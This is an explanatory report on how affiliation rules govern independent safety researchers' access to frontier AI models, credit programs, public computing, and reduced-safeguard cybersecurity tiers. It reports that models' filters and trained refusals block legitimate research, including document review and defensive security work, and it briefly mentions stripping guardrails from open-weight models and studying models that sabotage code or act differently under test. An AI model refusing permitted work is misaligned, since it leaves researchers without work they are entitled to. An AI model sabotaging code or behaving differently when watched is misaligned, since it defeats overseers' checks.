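# Affiliation requirements for access to frontier AI models and independent safety researchers

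## Levels of model access and who counts as an independent researcher

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access. Several also run access programs, which give approved outsiders benefits that ordinary customers do not get, such as free use or a version that refuses fewer requests. Many access programs have an affiliation requirement, meaning that applicants must have a recognized tie to an organization, such as a job at a university or a place in a research nonprofit. This requirement affects AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, because some of its research comes from independent researchers. They have no university, company or established institute behind them and usually live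 on grants or savings.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program pays for up to $1,000 of model use over twelve months. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to have "an active affiliation to an academic institution or other research organization", though research nonprofits may apply too. A university postdoc who wants to test whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to suspect a test would qualify. Someone with the same research plan and budget who finished a postdoc last year and lives on a six-month grant from a charitable fund would not, even though OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited financial and institutional resources. OpenAI ties the credits to the institution named in the application, so the postdoc would lose them on leaving the job and would have to apply again after moving to another university.

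A thousand dollars is a modest loss that a grant can cover. Other kinds of access are not for sale, so a grant cannot replace an employer in obtaining them.

### The levels of access

Standard access is paid use of a released model with its normal safeguards. A researcher can type into a chat window or, more usefully, write a program that sends the model thousands of prompts through an API (application programming interface). That is enough for behavioral research, such as measuring how often a model gives in to a false claim or lies under pressure. The postdoc and the grantee have the same access at this level.

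Free credits reduce researchers' bills without changing the model or its safeguards. With credits, they can run more repetitions, test more variants, or use a more expensive model than their budget would otherwise allow.

With reduced safeguards, the model refuses or blocks fewer sensitive requests from approved users. This setting matters to anyone studying what a model could do for a criminal who got past its defenses, because refusals make it hard to see what the model can do. It has also begun to matter for research with no obvious danger. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post on the gap between what company staff and outsiders can use, played down the problem because no outside safety researchers seemed to be complaining. In response, one reader reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on AI control, the study of how to use models safely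 even if they cannot be trusted. Another, who does strategy research at the institute Forethought, had used Anthropic's new model Fable for about five days and found that it blocked requests "reasonably often", though the work consisted of reviewing documents and thinking problems through. These are first-hand anecdotes from people inside organizations.

Fine-tuning lets researchers change a model by training it further on material they choose. They can plant a known flaw in a model and then check whether a safety test finds it. Access to internals lets them examine parts of a model such as its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt). Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces a given output, depends on this access. Anyone can get it for open-weight models, whose developers publish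 the parameters, but not for closed models.

Unreleased models are those the developer has not offered to the public, including new models before launch and versions that never go on sale. A researcher who tests a model before launch can affect the launch and study new behavior before millions of people encounter it. *Model access for third-parties* estimated that the best public models likely lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and noted that the strongest internal models were not for sale in late June 2026. Access was once looser. Commenters on the post recalled that, around 2023, independent researchers with no organization could use GPT-4's base model, the raw version before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. One of them remembered that a Slack message was enough to get access. That commenter also said that developers had never shared "helpful-only" models, which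 are finished assistants that follow instructions without the usual refusals, as freely.

The five levels can't be strictly ranked, because researchers want models for different purposes. Another commenter on the post distinguished using a model to speed up one's own work from studying the model itself. A theorist who wants help with a proof needs the strongest model available, but not its activations. Someone who studies how deception arises inside a network needs the activations, and may also want to write the start of the model's reply and see how the model continues.

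Bucknall and Trager (2023) made an earlier attempt to match kinds of research with kinds of access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They sorted access into five groups: sampling (sending prompts and collecting outputs), fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and background information such as the training data. They then reviewed published papers to see how often researchers had relied on each kind, and interviewed researchers about what they lacked. Some had dropped projects, notably on behavior that only the most capable systems show, because they could not get a suitable model. Others could observe a behavior but not explain its cause, because the developer had disclosed too little about the model's design and training. Most evaluations needed only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning, while interpretability research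 often needed to both inspect and modify the internals.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API". It would show the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, keep old versions running so that others can repeat an experiment, and offer fine-tuning and families of related models that differ in size or training. They wanted these functions available "at least for sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". An affiliation rule is one way to decide who is sufficiently trusted.

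The study dates from the GPT-4 period, and part of it is out of date. Its scheme of access levels doesn't cover safeguards. In 2023 it was reasonable to conclude that plain sampling was enough for most evaluations, but a 2026 model's safeguards may block a researcher's question about hacking, leaving no answer to evaluate.

### What "affiliation" can mean

Developers use the word for several different ties, and a person can have one without the others.

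Employment is the most familiar form of affiliation. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits applications for free workspaces to research faculty and postdocs at eligible institutions who have recent publications in one of the listed fields. Enrollment is a weaker form. Students can join the same program if an approved researcher invites them but cannot apply themselves, according to the University of Oklahoma's page for its staff, also titled *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

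An institutional email address often stands in for both. Oklahoma's researchers sign in with their university address, then confirm their status through SheerID, a commercial verification service. A developer can automate this kind of check for thousands of applicants, which is probably much of its appeal, but it works only for institutions the verifier recognizes.

Affiliation with a registered legal entity differs from other kinds because the entity can make commitments. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, an application form for less restricted biology work, requires applicants to show both an organizational affiliation and the authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The founder of a tiny nonprofit has both, but a junior employee of a large institute might have only the affiliation.

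In its narrowest sense, affiliation means a contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI". This description excludes even respected institutes that have never signed such an agreement.

A nonprofit with two staff is affiliated in some of these senses but not others. It is a legal entity that can employ its founders and give them email addresses at its own domain. It has no students or university address, and it is unlikely to have negotiated a service agreement. It can therefore apply for OpenAI's research credits but has no route into the academic program. Some projects have no legal entity of their own and work through a fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that receives and manages grants for them. The table gives the usual position, but individual cases differ.

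| Applicant | Employer | Enrollment | University email | Legal entity | Service agreement with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University postdoc | University | No | Yes | The university | Sometimes, through the university |
| Graduate student | Sometimes the university | Yes | Yes | The university | Sometimes, through the university |
| Two-person nonprofit | The nonprofit | No | No | Its own | Rarely |
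| Project with a fiscal sponsor | Varies | No | No | The sponsor's | Rarely |
| Solo grantee | None | No | No | None | No |

### The independent part of the field

Independent alignment research (alignment being the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) has run largely on small grants. The best-known source was the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026. EA Funds, the charity that housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average is roughly $42,000, or perhaps a year of one person's modest living costs. Some of these grants went to organizations or to work outside AI, so the total doesn't show how many independent alignment researchers were funded. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also takes applications from individuals and expects most grants to stay below $150,000, but it began with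 only about $1 million and was still raising money. Grants on Manifund, a platform for small charitable grants, are similar in size, such as $20,000 to the one-person group Luthien in April 2025 and $100,000 of bridge funding to Lyptus Research a year later.

Many independent researchers come out of training programs. The largest body of evidence concerns MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months and lets some of them continue. MATS followed up a group who stayed on for four extra months in 2024. Five months after the extension ended, six of the 18 who replied (33%) were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, and three had no job. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a larger survey from earlier in 2024, found that 29% of 72 respondents described their main work as independent alignment research and 49% had jobs or internships in the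 area, though fewer than half of the alumni answered.

For many of them, independence was a stopgap until they found a permanent job. Near the end of the 2024 extension, almost all of the 16 participants who filled in a questionnaire hoped to join an existing safety organization, and most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. MATS later found several still doing independent research while they looked for a permanent post. A researcher in this population may therefore have a host in June, none in September and an employer by the following spring, while their competence and intentions stay much the same.

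Others start their own organizations. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an active safety or security organization. Most such groups start very small, and at that stage a founder differs from an independent researcher mainly in having done the paperwork to set up an organization.

It is hard to say how many independent researchers there are. The best recent headcount of the whole field is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025. It estimates that 604 full-time equivalents work on the technical side, in 67 active organizations, and another 500 or so work in policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed organizations, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made what they called "an intuitive guess" at its size. Some of the guesses are probably low. One reader noticed that successive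 versions raised the figures for past years and inferred that the true number might be one and a half to two times as high. The author attributed part of the rise to a change in the calculation, which now assumes that an organization has had its current number of staff since its founding.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts people who work at AI safety organizations, as its author agreed with a critic, so people without an organization generally don't appear in its table. The table lists only two people individually, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and its other entries that name researchers cover whole groups. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, 21 of the 70 technical entries have three or fewer full-time equivalents, and together they hold 48 of the 645 positions. Not all 21 are independent, since they include security start-ups and a research group at George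 Washington University.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 predecessor of the same analysis, had the closest thing to a direct count of independents, a residual category of about 80 people that also included academics and trainees.

Later surveys of alumni do not fill the gap. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found about 80% of the people still in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. But he classified them quickly and partly by eye, included only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and gave no figure for independents. MATS (2026) reported on 123 alumni who answered a survey in late 2025, most of whom said they worked at AI safety organizations. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and people between grants have little reason to fill in a form about career outcomes.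 The report's cohort table also oddly places most respondents at both a safety organization and a frontier company, so it is a poor basis for working out who is at neither.

No reliable count of independent safety researchers exists, and nobody seems to have published a full headcount of the field for 2026. The 2024 alumni survey implies about twenty independents from a single program. The field seems to have at least several dozen independents, and a few hundred would also be consistent with the evidence. The 29% and 33% from MATS don't generalize to the whole field because they describe recent trainees, who are the most likely to be between positions.

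These figures also come almost entirely from North America and Europe. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) reports that independent safety work in China has "basically no money", and attributes much of this to rules that make it hard for philanthropists to fund organizations the state doesn't supervise. Chinese graduates who worry about AI risk can turn to an underfunded PhD track or a handful of jobs, but they usually end up working on the problem as a hobby.

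## Who can apply for free credits and research programs

Most access programs offer free use of products already on sale, such as credits for a released model or a year's subscription. Independent researchers tend to first encounter affiliation rules in these programs, because they take applications from the public and several invite safety research. The rules differ even within one company, and they change over time. For example, OpenAI changed its offer to academics within four months of launching it.

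### Two programs for safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic each give researchers who study AI risks about $1,000 in API credits, but they screen applicants differently. OpenAI states its "active affiliation" requirement in the FAQ for its Researcher Access Program, but not on the pages where people apply. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* encourages early-stage researchers to apply and lists topics from alignment to economic impacts. OpenAI's application portal adds interpretability and robustness. The only eligibility limit in either place is that applicants must live in a country where OpenAI sells API access, so an independent researcher could submit a proposal without learning of the affiliation rule.

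The rule fits OpenAI's stated preference for people with few institutional resources if OpenAI means, say, a doctoral student at a poorly funded university. It makes much less sense for someone with no institution, who has the fewest institutional resources of anyone. Under the written rule, a two-person nonprofit qualifies if it wants the credits for research rather than operations. But OpenAI does not define "research organization", and it is unclear whether a grantee who names a fiscal sponsor would qualify. OpenAI says its reviewers judge whether a proposal fits the program and, to prevent fraud, confirm that the applicant and the institution are legitimate, but a solo applicant has no institution for them to confirm.

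The review timetable can also delay research. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who finishes a proposal in early January would probably receive nothing before April, and the wait would take up half or more of a six-month grant. A researcher who applies in July during a summer placement may have lost that affiliation by the September review.

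Anthropic publishes no affiliation rule for its equivalent program. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) invites applications from alignment researchers who work on topics the company considers high priority. Successful applicants get $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It asks research programs with many members to apply once, through a single account, and share the credits.

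The application form may well still ask for an institution, but Anthropic does not publish any rule that disqualifies applicants without one. In *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, an earlier version of the same help article, Anthropic told applicants to email their role and the name of their "research or academic institution". It also asked for a short research plan, links to their most relevant alignment work, and LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles if they had them. These instructions apparently predate July 2024, when Anthropic substantially revised the program and moved applications to an online form. The current article mentions only "details about your team and research topic".

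Anthropic also reveals very little about how it chooses. It receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and reserves the right to reject any of them for any reason. It does not reply to unsuccessful applicants, who have to infer the result when they hear nothing after the monthly review. Reviewers with that many applications may well favor familiar universities or institutes, and outsiders cannot check whether they do. Independent researchers can learn from OpenAI's FAQ that they are ineligible, without having to apply. With Anthropic they have some chance, of unknown size, and the short application takes little effort. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore better for them, though the lack of a written affiliation rule is only weak evidence that independents win awards.

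### Offers to academics and scientists

Both companies offer far more to scientists who hold a post at an institution. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* described it as a year of use roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription, which made each place worth about $2,400. A successful applicant could also invite four colleagues. By mid-November about 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026). OpenAI then announced 50,000 further grants, first come, first served among eligible applicants, and a goal of reaching 200,000 researchers. The newer grants are smaller, each providing three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to twelve months. One seat is for the applicant and two are for collaborators, who no longer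 have to work at the same institution.

Applicants need a publication from the past three years, and NDTV reports that a preprint on a public server such as arXiv counts. An independent researcher can easily meet this requirement and still be ineligible for lack of an academic post. Axios noted that OpenAI had aimed the offer at mathematics and the sciences rather than at people who study AI itself. But computer science is an eligible field, so a university researcher in AI safety can apply.

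Independent researchers excluded from this program mostly lose a tool for everyday work. The New Indian Express article *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers* reported at the launch that the program did not include API credits. A chat subscription helps with reading, coding and drafting, but it is poorly suited to an experiment that sends a model ten thousand prompts.

Anthropic's plan for scientists includes API credits. Under the terms in *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), effective August 27, the head of a research group at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute can get 1 to 25 seats for twelve months. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times the use, cost $15 a month. The first round has room for 10,000 scientists, and companies cannot apply. Most eligibility checks are done within seven business days. The plan's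 help page lists a monthly API allowance of $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500 for the group. A lab with five premium seats would pay $75 a month and receive $500 in API credits. Over a year, that is $6,000 in credits for $900, while an independent alignment researcher who wins an award from the External Researcher Access Program normally gets $1,000.

The founder of a very small nonprofit might try to apply as the "equivalent" of a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group. Anthropic decides eligibility at its sole discretion and does not say whether a two-person group counts as a research institute.

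Google's eligibility rule for research credits is narrower than OpenAI's. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers API credits and higher rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can send in a given time) through the Gemini Academic Program. Safety is among the subjects Google wants evaluations to cover. Only people at an academic institution or an "academic research organization" can apply, which seems to exclude a research nonprofit that OpenAI would accept. Google reviews applications monthly and can withdraw credits at its discretion. The eligibility clause was the same in October 2025 and in a copy archived on June 26, 2026, in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026).

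### Programs that take individuals

Anthropic's largest credit awards are open to people without an institution. In *Expanding support for scientists*, its August 2026 announcement of the Team plan, Anthropic raised the limit for its AI for Science program to $50,000 in credits per project and said that "any researcher is eligible to apply". The official rules of August 25 allow adults to enter as individuals and require anyone with an employer or university to get its consent. Anthropic scores the applications and checks each one for biosecurity risks.

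This is a recent change, or at least a clarification. As late as July 2026, Anthropic's help page limited the program to "researchers attached to research institutions", counted that attachment as a sign of scientific merit, and capped awards at $20,000 over six months. The official rules are newer and binding, so they should prevail. Reviewers may still favor applicants with an institution, which the rules would allow.

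AI for Science also may not suit alignment work. The program began with biology and opened to other sciences in August, and Anthropic says it has backed hundreds of projects. Anthropic also says it wants ambitious projects that need a lot of computing. An alignment researcher could present an experiment as computer science, but Anthropic runs a separate program for safety, with an award one-fiftieth the size.

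OpenAI also lets independent researchers apply to one program, the Economic Research Exchange, whose form asks for a "University, research organization, company, or independent affiliation". Through it, OpenAI chooses outside researchers for joint work on the economic effects of AI, which can include approved, privacy-protected use of OpenAI's data. Applicants send a proposal of up to three pages. If OpenAI is interested, it may invite them to a conversation and give the person who would do the analysis a technical screening. Few independent safety researchers are economists, so the program will help few of them, but it shows that OpenAI can assess a person without an institution by reading proposals individually and testing the applicant's skills.

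Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a similar pilot with the company's usage data. Anthropic started with institutions: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations in aggregate, without seeing the raw text. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. It has since posted an interest form for any researcher who could use the data, but has not yet committed to how many it can take.

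Thinking Machines, an AI start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, comes closest to running a safety program that judges only the project and the people. Its *Safety Research Grants* asked for a one-page summary and the CVs of everyone involved by September 25, 2026. Applicants had to give organizational details, including a tax number, only "if applicable". The company assesses relevance, feasibility, whether the proposed measurements are sound, and how easily others could reuse the method. It provides model access and support for up to six months. Feasibility covers the team and its resources, so a solo applicant could score lower on it, but having no employer does not disqualify them.

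### Public computing time

Governments offer researchers time on supercomputers rather than credits for commercial models. Researchers can use this time to run and modify open-weight models, including their internals. Applicants to these schemes also need an organization, though the British scheme accepts almost any registered body.

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot pools computing and other resources for research. As of July 2026, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* limits proposals to researchers and educators at US-based institutions, including nonprofits, as well as start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants must use an institutional email address, not a personal one. These rules allow a two-person American nonprofit with its own domain to apply but exclude a grantee who has only a Gmail address.

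The main British scheme is the AI Research Resource, run with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder. Its Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* (updated October 2026), gives projects up to 10,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, to use within three months. UKRI says the route is for academic, commercial and "individual research", but the project lead must have a contract with an organization that outlasts the project, and the application cannot include Gmail addresses. Under UKRI's November 2025 guidance, the organization can be a charity, a nonprofit or a UK-registered business of any size.

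A solo researcher in Britain could therefore register a company, sign a contract with it and apply. But under the 2025 guidance, only recognized research organizations can apply to do fundamental research, so the company may be ineligible for some alignment work. The company must also show that the free computing makes up no more than 70% of the project's costs, or 45% for development work close to a product, and fund the rest itself.

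The Gateway route gives little weight to applicants' reputations. One member of the delivery team reviews each application briefly and places it in one of three tiers. UKRI then allocates the available hours partly at random, starting with the top tier and giving priority to people who have not used the computers before. It aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* also lists a Rapid Access route of up to 20,000 hours for small and medium-sized organizations.

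UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July 2026, offered the largest awards, from 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. Project leads could have a "substantial relationship" with their organization instead of a contract, but leads of academic projects had to be employees at lecturer level or above. Each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals. The priorities were scientific fields such as fusion and medicine, so safety research did not clearly fit unless it counted as new AI methods for science.

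| Program and date of rules | Eligibility clause | What recipients get | Selection | Open to a solo grantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program, June 2026 | "active affiliation to an academic institution or other research organization", or a research nonprofit | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Quarterly review of relevance and legitimacy | No |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program, March 2026 | "researchers working on AI safety and alignment topics that we consider high priority" | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Monthly review, no reasons given | Yes |
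| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November 2026 | "research faculty member or postdoctoral researcher affiliated with an eligible academic institution" | Three Plus seats for up to 12 months | First come, first served after checks | No |
| Anthropic, Team plan for scientists, August 2026 | "principal investigators (PIs) or equivalent at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes" | 1 to 25 free or $15 seats for 12 months | Check of post and institution | No |
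| Anthropic, AI for Science, August 2026 | "Any researcher is eligible to apply" | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Scored application and biosecurity check | Yes |
| OpenAI, Economic Research Exchange, June 2026 | "University, research organization, company, or independent affiliation" | Joint research, sometimes with usage data | Proposal, conversation, technical screening | Yes |
| Thinking Machines, Safety Research Grants, September 2026 | Organizational details "if applicable" | Up to six months of model access and support | Four criteria, review within a week | Apparently |
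| Google, Gemini Academic Program, June 2026 | "affiliated with a valid academic institution, or academic research organization" | API credits and higher rate limits | Monthly review | No |
| Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, US research resource pilot, July 2026 | "US-based researchers and educators from US-based institutions" | Computing and other resources for 12 months | Review of proposals | No |
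| UKRI, Gateway route, October 2026 | "a contract (of longer duration than your proposed project) with your organisation" | Up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months | Brief review, then partly random | Only through a registered body |

### What a grant can buy instead

Researchers who are turned down by one of these programs can usually still do the work if they pay for model access. Anthropic tells applicants that they can open an account and use its released models through the API immediately, without contacting the company, and that they can buy credits while they wait for a decision. People who receive free credits must follow the same usage policy as paying customers. Anthropic also lets users request certain retired models at normal prices, which helps researchers repeat old experiments.

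A $1,000 award is about 2.4% of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of roughly $42,000, and a researcher who expects to need that money can ask a funder to include it. Going without the award is harder for people between grants who pay for experiments from savings, and for newcomers who need results before anyone will fund them. These groups are also the least likely to have an affiliation.

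Larger awards are harder to replace with grant money. Renting 10,000 GPU hours at $2 an hour would cost $20,000, nearly half the average grant, and the maximum AI for Science award exceeds the average grant. Money alone isn't enough to get Google's higher rate limits or OpenAI's usage data, though the usage data is open to independent researchers.

Affiliation doesn't help people in countries the developers don't serve. Anthropic provides no credits where Claude is not officially available, and people there can't buy access either. Its AI for Science rules exclude legal residents of China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, even those who work at leading universities.

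## Who can get reduced safeguards and unreleased models

A grant can pay for ordinary use of a model, but money doesn't guarantee access to a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI tells customers that neither a contract nor a purchase secures a place in its cybersecurity program, and Anthropic reviews every applicant to its own program. Both companies loosen safeguards separately for each field. In cybersecurity, individuals can apply to either company for only the lowest level of extra access. In biology, OpenAI accepts only organizations. Developers give unreleased models mostly to partners they choose.

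### Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers

Security professionals and criminals often ask a model for the same thing. To judge whether a reported flaw is serious, a defender may need an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic screens such requests with classifiers, automated filters that block anything suspicious, and loosens the filters for people it has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers the company introduced on October 6, 2026.

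| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
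| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Some activity remains off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

All three tiers include the same models and differ only in what the filters let through. The models include the Mythos family, the most capable at hacking that Anthropic has built. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to organizations that secure critical software, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. By December an individual with Defense Access could use it without an affiliation on an ordinary paid plan, though Pro subscribers had to pay extra. Anthropic still required an affiliation for the looser filters.

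To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID, sometimes takes a live selfie, describes their security work and accepts terms that normally let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse. It covers independent bug hunting under the rules of a bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Work for clients needs a separate approval, and Anthropic wants the name and title of a company officer who signs off, which a freelancer without a company can't provide.

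It is less clear whether an alignment researcher would qualify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and CNA both describe the eligible researchers as people with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's help article doesn't state that condition, but describes the program as one for "security professionals". Someone who studies whether a model sabotages code under supervision may run into the same filters as a malware analyst but have no vulnerability reports to show.

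Help Net Security reports that Anthropic compared the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

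The challenges consist of attacks, which Defense Access doesn't cover, so the filters presumably worked as Anthropic intended. The test therefore doesn't show how useful Defense Access is to a malware analyst. The gap matters more for safety research, because safety researchers try to measure how far a model can get in an attack. An independent evaluator with Defense Access would have recorded an 8% success rate for a model that could reach 68%.

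#### What an organization has to prove

To get Red Team Access, an organization must attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, company-domain accounts, devices it controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. It must also show that it does offensive security work. An established testing firm can do this with an accreditation such as CREST, full membership in an international forum of incident responders, or a recent credit as a discoverer in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. The proof must be in the firm's own name, so independent researchers can't use their own CVE credits to qualify for this tier.

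Companies with an internal red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, submit different documents. They provide evidence of a security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They also name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply certifications, public work or a redacted report from the team.

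Anthropic has a separate route for smaller testing firms that lack any of the established firms' proofs. Such a firm needs all of the following:

- a company that has been registered for a year or more
- a public description of the testing it sells
- two or more staff who hold certificates in offensive testing
- a document that proves client work within the past year, such as a reference or a report with the confidential parts removed

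Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, but Anthropic doesn't require applicants to be large or well known. Two certified testers with a year-old company and one recent client could apply. A lone tester who registers a company still doesn't qualify, because the minimum is two people. This is stricter than UKRI's Gateway route, where a solo researcher can qualify by registering a business and signing a contract with it.

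Very small AI safety nonprofits mostly fall outside these categories. Two alignment researchers with their own legal entity can apply for Defense Access as an organization, but for Red Team Access they would have to run a penetration-testing business (breaking into clients' systems with permission) or maintain the kind of certified security program that larger companies have. They also can't easily share another organization's approval, because an organization may add only members of the team it named in its application. Every administrator counts toward the cap of 75. If an organization that uses the API exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back within the limit.

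Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. Anthropic intends it for teams that test systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Operating a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and must list the tasks they can't do under Red Team Access.

Some affiliations count against an applicant. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several reasons the company might refuse an organization. One is the legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

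The October version set a target of seven business days for decisions, and in December the target for Defense Access was two days. By December, Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand, but qualified applicants got Defense Access while they waited. Anthropic scheduled stricter login rules for Defense Access from December 15, when ordinary long-lived API keys stop working for that tier. In October, it told individuals that only Defense Access was available to them "at this time", and this was still true in December.

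### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two levels of trusted access. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking that a patch works. Red covers authorized attacks and controlled vulnerability research. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Since September 1, 2026, their accounts have needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

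OpenAI's rule for Red seems to have changed during the autumn. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's August announcement of the two levels, described both as available to "approved individuals" as well as organizations. By November 30, OpenAI said that only approved business and enterprise organizations could get Red and that individuals could not apply. It added that some individuals "may have access as an exception", without explaining who they were or how they got it. They may be people OpenAI approved before it tightened the rule.

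Blue's value depends on the model, and sometimes on the organization around the user.

| Model | Blue on an individual's own account | Blue inside a Red-approved organization's workspace | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
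| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals after separate approval |

The GPT-6 Astra row shows the effect of affiliation more clearly than any other rule in these programs. Suppose a freelance researcher with Blue approval asks Astra to help confirm a vulnerability. She gets standard safeguards, the same as a customer with no approval. A security firm with Red approval then hires her, and its administrator enables her for Blue but not Red. When she asks Astra the same question, she now gets reduced refusals, although her personal approval level, skill, record and intentions haven't changed.

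The firm has passed OpenAI's review, an administrator decides who can use the setting and can withdraw it, and OpenAI has a business to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The comparison therefore shows how much the organization adds to her individual approval, but not how much of that is due to the firm's name and how much to the controls that come with it. At a company that has only Blue approval, she would get the same standard safeguards as on her own account.

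OpenAI requires Red approval for reduced refusals on the GPT-6.2 models, even for Blue users in the right workspace. An individual with Blue who wants a more permissive model therefore has to go back to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or something older. Anthropic's individual users get the newest models, but with filters that still block most offensive work.

Even where Blue works as designed, it may not change much. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on requests in advanced areas such as building exploit chains and bypassing authentication. The model completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The gain from Blue is small because it removes the external filters that screen requests, but the model's training still leads it to refuse many of them. GPT-5.6 Cyber is trained differently. Its predecessor completed 57.3%, and security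 researchers had complained about that model's persistent refusals.

OpenAI wrote this test and filled it with requests that go beyond Blue's purpose, so the 2.0% doesn't describe how Blue performs on everyday defense. The test also measures whether the model carries out a request, not whether the attack works. Still, the three figures resemble Anthropic's 0, 4 and 34 out of 50. In both companies' tests, the first level of approval helps users very little on offensive tasks, and the large gain comes at the level that requires an organization.

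OpenAI announced a stronger model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on November 5. Red-approved organizations need further approval to use it, which includes a check of their security setup. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, notes that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Some researchers complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is second-hand and comes from people with an interest in looser rules. Independent safety researchers can also strip the refusals from an open-weight model and study that, but they would be learning about a different model from the one in question.

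### Biology

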